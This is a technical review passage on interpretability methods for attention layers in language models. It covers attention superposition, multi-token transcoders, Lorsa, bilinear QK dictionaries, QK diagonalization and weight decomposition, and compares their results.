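Most tests of what a head does, including the sweep over years, take the head as the unit to describe, but heads may be the wrong units. Haiku's line-width head has three unrelated behaviours, and other behaviours seem to involve several heads at once. MLP neurons had the same problem, and researchers partly got around it by training transcoders, whose features are easier to read. Several groups have since trained substitutes for attention layers. Most of these reproduce what a layer writes, and only some help to explain where it attends.

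### One behaviour, several heads

A layer may need more attentional behaviours than it has heads. *Attention superposition* is the idea that the layer then spreads each behaviour over several heads, while each head takes part in several behaviours, much as an MLP layer spreads concepts over its neurons. Researchers at Anthropic showed in early 2024 that this is possible in a toy model. The model stored five known behaviours in two heads, according to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

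One head can cancel the unwanted part of what another copies, because later layers read only the sum of what the heads write. Suppose a layer has to copy a name from "Sally" but not from "Bob", and a "name" feature has an activation of 5 at both. Head 2 writes the name in the opposite direction from head 1, so head 2's weights count as negative.

| Position | "Name" feature | Head 1 weight | Head 2 weight | Difference | Amount copied |
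|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | 5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| "Bob" | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0 |
| "visiting" | 0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Together, the heads copy only from "Sally", but a plot of head 1 alone would show it attending to both names, and a plot of head 2 alone would show it attending mostly to "visiting".

It is less clear that language models do this. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they suspected it but knew of no confirmed example in a real model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. The heads that jointly track line width in Haiku don't qualify, because each of them makes sense alone. They also doubt that the existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, reflect what happens in real heads.

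Several heads can share a behaviour without superposition. If four heads only attend to the previous token, for example, each can still be interpreted correctly on its own. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore reserves the term "superposition" for layers that implement more computations than the number of heads they use. Most measurements so far show only that behaviours are spread across heads.

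### SAEs on the layer's output

The simplest substitute is an SAE trained on the attention layer's output. Its loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps few features active. Because the layer's output is a sum over heads and the positions they read from, each feature's activation (before its threshold) splits exactly into one contribution per head and position. An analyst can therefore see, for example, that an "English" feature came from "Vancouver" through a particular head.

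The split multiplies values by attention weights taken from the original model, and no part of the SAE uses queries or keys. The split therefore shows where the information comes from but not why the model attends there.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, added such SAEs to Anthropic's attribution graphs. The new graphs showed the layer and position at which attention had moved information, whereas the original graphs had merged all routes. The gain was smaller than they had expected, because the new features often resembled those already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. They also note that the mix of heads contributing to each feature changes from prompt to prompt.

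The reconstructions also lose information in some layers. Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of one GPT-2 small attention layer at a time with its reconstruction and ran the "Mary and John" task. The reconstructions of layers 1 to 6 preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right name, but those of layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, weakened it.

### Multi-token transcoders

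A *multi-token transcoder* (MTC) connects features to heads permanently. It reads the residual stream before a layer and predicts the output of the layer's attention:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_j \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_f(x_j)$$

An encoder computes the activation $a_f$ of each feature at every key position $j$. Each feature has one learned weight $\lambda_{f,h}$ per head, and these weights mix the original heads' patterns $A^h$ into a pattern for that feature. This pattern carries the activation to the query position, where the feature writes along its direction $d_f$. The "Sally" example is an MTC feature with a $\lambda$ of 1 for head 1 and −1 for head 2.

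Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. The loss combined the squared error, a penalty on the activations, and a penalty on strongly negative inputs to the encoder's threshold. The last penalty keeps features from becoming permanently inactive. An MTC can also predict the whole residual stream after the layer. It then gets an extra attention pattern in which each position attends only to itself, so that some features can perform the MLP's computation.

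Many features had interpretable attention patterns. One attended to whatever broke a regularity, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mostly on heads already known to do induction, and several of these features often had nearly identical mixes of heads. Other features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do because softmax weights are never negative. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what purpose this pattern serves.

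The best-known evidence for attention superposition comes from a restricted MTC in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features per token as the ordinary MTC. Its features also looked worse, attending more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate support for superposition, which seems about right. The restriction gives the substitute less freedom, so some loss was likely anyway. Features tied to one head would also do worse if redundant induction heads shared a job, even if each head were easy to interpret. The result is good evidence against using single heads as units, but it doesn't confirm that heads mix behaviours in the way the toy model does.

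They also tested whether where a layer attends depends on what it copies. They trained ordinary SAE features on the residual stream and then learned how to move those features through single heads. The results were much harder to interpret than features learned together with their movement. Their error was also about the same or worse, except where very few features were active and the error was high. If where a layer attends does depend on what it copies, a dictionary of only query and key features will miss part of how the layer divides its work.

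Behaviours may also spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which held the clearest induction heads. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones at the same error. They call this significant evidence of cross-layer representations. But both layers compute their values from the residual stream, which carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so some sharing would appear even if the two layers attended for unrelated reasons.

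An MTC takes its attention patterns from the original model, as do replacement models that freeze them. It shows that a feature mixes heads 1 and 2, but not why head 1 gives "Sally" a weight of 0.6. For many features, examples of where they attend are enough to guess the reason. Jermyn and colleagues note that such examples aren't enough for multiple-choice questions, where all the interesting logic is in choosing which option to attend to.

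### A wider attention layer

Before MTCs, the same team had tried to learn the patterns as well. Their *attention replacement layer* is an ordinary attention layer with many more heads than the original, trained to give the same output from the same input. Each of its heads should then perform one behaviour. To push the heads towards simplicity, they added a penalty for each head:

$$\left[\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

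The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to be small for low-rank matrices. The limits on $\beta$ determine which behaviours the penalty separates. Suppose all nonzero singular values are 1. If one head contains two unrelated skip-trigrams, both matrices have a norm of 2 and the penalty is $4^{\beta}$. Putting the skip-trigrams in separate heads gives a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, which is lower when $\beta$ is above ½. An induction head that matches three tokens and copies three directions has a penalty of $9^{\beta}$. Splitting it into nine rank-1 heads gives a total of 9, which is higher when $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta$ at 0.75, the penalty for the skip-trigrams is 2.83 together and 2 apart, and the penalty for the induction head is 5.2 whole and 9 split.

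Calculating the nuclear norm directly takes a lot of compute, but penalizing the squared entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ has the same effect on their product. Training was still difficult. Jermyn and colleagues found heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The design had many settings to tune, lacked a clear measure for comparing versions, and was hard to scale to large numbers of heads. They think the approach can probably work, but they set it aside for narrower experiments.

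### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

The team behind the Othello study of feature pairs got a similar design to work by compromising on the queries and keys. *Low-Rank Sparse Attention* (Lorsa) has thousands of units per layer, and each copies a single number from each position and writes along a single direction:

$$z_i^u = \sum_j A^u_{ij}\,(w_v^u \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^u\, w_o^u$$

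At each query position, only the $K$ units with the largest $z$ contribute. The loss is the squared error against the original layer's output. Lorsa computes its patterns $A^u$ from its own query and key matrices.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
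| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Size of each query and key | 64 | 128 |

As a compromise, groups of 64 or 128 units share one QK circuit as wide as an original head's (third and fifth rows). He et al. would have preferred a small, separate circuit for every unit, but the error rose sharply when they made queries and keys narrower than the original's while keeping the total number of parameters unchanged. The error also rose when there were fewer separate QK circuits than original heads. An analyst who wants to know why the layer attends somewhere therefore has eight times as many QK circuits to study in Lorsa as in the original, each as hard to read as before.

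The units are readable. In 24 comparisons on Pythia, language-model descriptions of Lorsa units and of SAE features did about equally well, with Lorsa winning six, losing three and tying 15. One unit does induction only for the word "you". It attends from a word such as "thank" to an earlier "you" that followed the same word. Two of the original model's induction heads contribute to this unit almost equally.

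In Llama, six units handle the operands in "36+62=". For 36, one unit responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 activates all three. For 62, one unit responds to numbers ending in 2, another to numbers from 55 to 99, and another to numbers from 38 to 63.

He and colleagues counted how many of Pythia's original heads it takes to account for 90% of each unit's output. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, which fits only those that need at least three. These counts don't settle the question of superposition, because a unit can depend on several heads that are each recognisable, as the "you" unit does with its two induction heads.

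Most Lorsa units never became active, and early attempts to find units that compose with one another through their queries or keys failed. In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a type of induction unit that matches characters instead of whole tokens, and report clean circuits in a toy transformer made entirely of sparse parts. The attention nodes in Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B are Lorsa units.

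### Learning the pattern instead of the output

An alternative is to make the pattern itself the training target. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this for layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. One sparse dictionary reads the residual stream and produces the queries of all 12 heads, and another produces the keys. The loss is

$$D\big(A,\ \hat{q}\hat{k}\big) + D\big(A,\ \hat{q}k\big) + D\big(A,\ q\hat{k}\big) + \text{sparsity penalties}$$

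Each $D$ is the KL divergence between the true pattern $A$ and the pattern computed from the given queries and keys. A hat marks a reconstruction. The mixed terms tie each dictionary to the model's real vectors. Without them, the dictionaries could rotate all queries and keys together, which leaves every dot product unchanged. The post's author later told a reader that training also converged without these terms, but more slowly and with slightly more error.

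The choice of target matters because most of what varies in queries and keys never affects the pattern. Suppose two positions have scores of −8 and −5 while a third has a score of 4. An SAE trained to rebuild the keys would use features to tell the first two apart, but the softmax gives both almost no weight. When the researchers briefly tried SAEs that rebuild queries and keys directly, they needed about 16,000 features to get comparable patterns. Their own dictionaries had 2,400 features each, with 14 to 20 active at a time, and most of the 2,400 were never used:

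| Layer | Query features in use | Key features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 |

The next step is to find which query features matter to which key features. Multiplying the two dictionaries' output directions gives one weight for each pair of features in each head, about 69 million in all. A learned mask then removes as many weights as possible while keeping the attention patterns accurate. It removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. Most of the removed weights involved unused features, but the mask also removed roughly 80 to 90% of the weights between features in use.

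Some of the surviving pairs answer questions from earlier work. In layer 10, a key feature for names paired most strongly with a query feature active where a name is likely to come next. This was the top pair for both a head that copies names and the head that suppresses copies, so the two heads attend for the same reason but write different outputs. Another query feature, active on titles, also drew attention to names, but the copying head responded to the two query features with different strengths. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that GPT-2 may have several seemingly redundant name-copying heads because each specializes in certain contexts.

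One query feature was active on a large share of tokens and could not be interpreted without its key partner, which was active only on the beginning-of-text marker. Several heads used this pair, so the attention sink in these heads depends partly on the query and is not just a constant bias.

The patterns looked accurate, and running GPT-2 with them reversed almost all of the increase in loss caused by removing the real patterns. But the researchers note that removing a layer's patterns doesn't hurt the model very much, so the test isn't demanding. Many features and pairs were also hard to interpret. Each layer needed the full table of pairs before the mask could shrink it, which may make the method impractical for large dictionaries.

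### QK diagonalization

Anthropic's *QK diagonalization* avoids the table by allowing only matched pairs. Feature 1 on the query side interacts only with feature 1 on the key side, feature 2 only with feature 2, and so on:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_n f_n(q_i)\, g_n(k_j), \qquad \hat{A}_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(\hat{s}_{ij})$$

The encoders $f_n$ and $g_n$ take the head's query and key vectors as input. Two such units would be enough for the two matches in the "Aunt Mary Sue" example. Jermyn and colleagues minimized the squared error between the true and rebuilt patterns, with penalties on the query activations, the key activations and their products, plus the penalty against silent features. Later versions covered all the heads in a layer, with learned weights for how much each unit adds to each head's score.

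When $f_n$ and $g_n$ are single numbers, the unit has rank 1. The team wanted rank-1 units to reach a normalized squared error of about 0.25 or less with far fewer active units than the query has entries, but no setup met both conditions. The number of active units matters because a score from 64-number queries and keys is already an exact sum of 64 terms, so a substitute with as many active units would be no simpler.

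In almost every variant, around 1,000 induction features made nearly all of the net contribution to the attention scores, regardless of dictionary size. With one head, the rest were almost never active. With several heads, the rest were active, but half raised the scores and half lowered them, so they cancelled out. Jermyn and colleagues found this puzzling because these features incurred a sparsity penalty without reducing the error.

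They don't explain why induction was the exception, but its structure suggests a reason. Matching "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X" divides into many narrow pairs, and only one or a few are active at a time, which is what the training rewards. A preference for nearby tokens, or for anything the model has marked as relevant, doesn't divide this way. Under the diagonal rule, a key property that attracts several kinds of query, as names did in GPT-2, may also need a separate copy for each. By contrast, the dictionaries of Wynroe and Sharkey let any of 20 active query features pair with any of 20 active key features, so up to 400 pairs could contribute to one score.

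The induction features covered much more than repeated tokens, with units for surnames, for syllables within words beginning with C or K, and for words about directions. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the failure elsewhere was due to the rank-1 design rather than poor training, and moved on to units whose encoders return several numbers and combine them with a dot product.

### Splitting the original weights

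A later approach keeps the original layer and divides up its weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, dated April 2026 and led by researchers at Goodfire, did this for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of many rank-1 matrices called subcomponents. A trained network predicts which subcomponents matter for each token, and the rest must be removable in any combination without changing the model's output. During training, an adversary searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most. This requirement keeps the method from treating two subcomponents as unimportant just because they cancel each other.

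The query pieces and key pieces of a layer span all its heads. Multiplying them out gives each head's score as a sum over query-key pairs, with the rotary embedding included. In the layer the researchers studied most, only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, which makes 720 possible pairs for six heads.

One query piece and one key piece, each needed on almost every token, interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones. Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, including the obvious candidate for a previous-token head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Removing other query pieces made no visible difference. The first query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, mostly at longer distances.

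Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually has an effect only if an earlier "it", "there" or "here" activates one of two key pieces. Together, these pieces roughly detect phrases like "it is" and "there seems", mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in another, though the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A list of feature pairs for one prompt would show the same match, but because the pieces are parts of the weights, the analyst can also see in which heads and at which distances the match is strong.

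The pieces reproduce the model imperfectly. With all of them switched on, the loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. With only the pieces marked as needed, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original had reached after 8 to 12% of its training. A long enough adversarial search also breaks the reproduction. The KL divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly describes the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination as only partly satisfied.

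*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2's name task. In a duplicate-token head, the pieces that contributed most to attention from the second "John" to the first were active mainly on "John", and removing them suppressed that attention. The method found no piece specific to "Mary".

| Substitute | What training compares | Source of the attention pattern | Outcome |
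|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Layer output | Borrowed from the model | Readable features, small gain in attribution graphs |
| Multi-token transcoder | Layer output or the stream after it | Mix of the model's patterns | Half to a quarter as many active features as with one head each |
| Attention replacement layer | Layer output | Learned | Some readable heads, unresolved training problems |
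| Lorsa | Layer output | Learned, one QK circuit per group of units | Readable units, QK circuits as wide as the original's |
| Bilinear dictionaries | Attention pattern | Learned from pairs of features | Accurate patterns in three GPT-2 layers |
| QK diagonalization, rank 1 | Attention pattern | Learned from matched pairs | Too much error, except for induction |
| Parameter decomposition | Whole model's output | Pieces of the model's own weights | Readable pairs, weak against long adversarial search |

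### How many dimensions does one behaviour need?

Two of these attempts got stuck on the width of the QK circuit, and there are two views of what that implies. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of rank-1 heads cannot imitate every real head well. If so, even the right units will have several dimensions, and researchers have little experience interpreting them. Luger and colleagues hope that most behaviours fit into two to six dimensions, but think some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. Their candidate for such a case is Haiku's answer-selection head.

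Other results look much simpler. Lee and colleagues found one dimension for each category in filter heads, and two or three for an item's place in a list. In small models, splitting attention scores by singular vectors usually left only a few terms per prompt. If 15 query pieces suffice for a layer of the Goodfire model, no head in that layer needs a rank above 15, although each head's queries have 128 entries.

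These findings conflict less than they seem to, because some concern the dimensions a head uses on one prompt or for one property, and others concern the dimensions it needs across all text. An induction head may use a single match on one prompt and still need all its dimensions to distinguish thousands of tokens. That head can still be understood despite its high rank, because one rule ("the same token") covers all the matches. The answer-selection head is harder to understand because nobody has found a precise rule that covers its cases. The evidence from the Goodfire model also comes only from a small early layer.

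On the OV side, Jermyn and colleagues expected two families of behaviour, narrow ones like skip-trigrams that copy one thing and broad ones like induction that copy almost anything. But when they grouped MTC features that share an attention pattern, the group sizes varied smoothly, with no such division. Replacement layers whose units each write one direction therefore split broad behaviours into many parts. Lorsa, for example, has separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and Italian. Luger and colleagues think each such set might be easier to understand as a single behaviour.

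### Same output, different mechanism

A transcoder has the same form as the MLP it imitates, which gives some reason to hope that it works the same way. Luger and colleagues point out that there is no such obvious form for a replacement of the attention layer, so arbitrarily chosen units may match the layer's output in a different way. For example, information about "Sally" may be available both at "Sally" and at the comma after it. If the model attends to "Sally", a replacement that reads the information from the comma could match the output perfectly but misidentify where the model attended.

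Lorsa's training never compares its attention patterns with the original layer's, so Lorsa could reproduce the layer's output with different patterns. When He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's QK circuits to the original heads', Lorsa left 12.4% of the output's variance unexplained. When Lorsa learned its QK circuits from a random start, it left 11.3% unexplained. They conclude that Lorsa learns something that the original QK parameters don't contain. But the original layer computes its output with those same parameters, so the improvement must come from the substitute's other restrictions. The new patterns might isolate behaviours that the heads mix together, as the theory of superposition predicts, or they might only compensate for units that can each copy just one number. The gap of about one percentage point also shows that the output only weakly constrains the pattern.

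MTCs are safer in this respect because they can only recombine patterns the model produced, and the split weights are safer still because they add up to the model's own weights. Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionaries must match the real patterns, but several sets of feature pairs could produce the same pattern. Luger and colleagues suggest trying the existing decompositions on a few early heads that people already understand. The line-width head would be a natural test case.

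Another approach is to change the model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a trained language model so that its heads attend to few positions. Attribution graphs of the fine-tuned model had fewer components between one feature and the next. However, these graphs describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original, and an analyst still has to explain why its heads attend to the few positions that remain.
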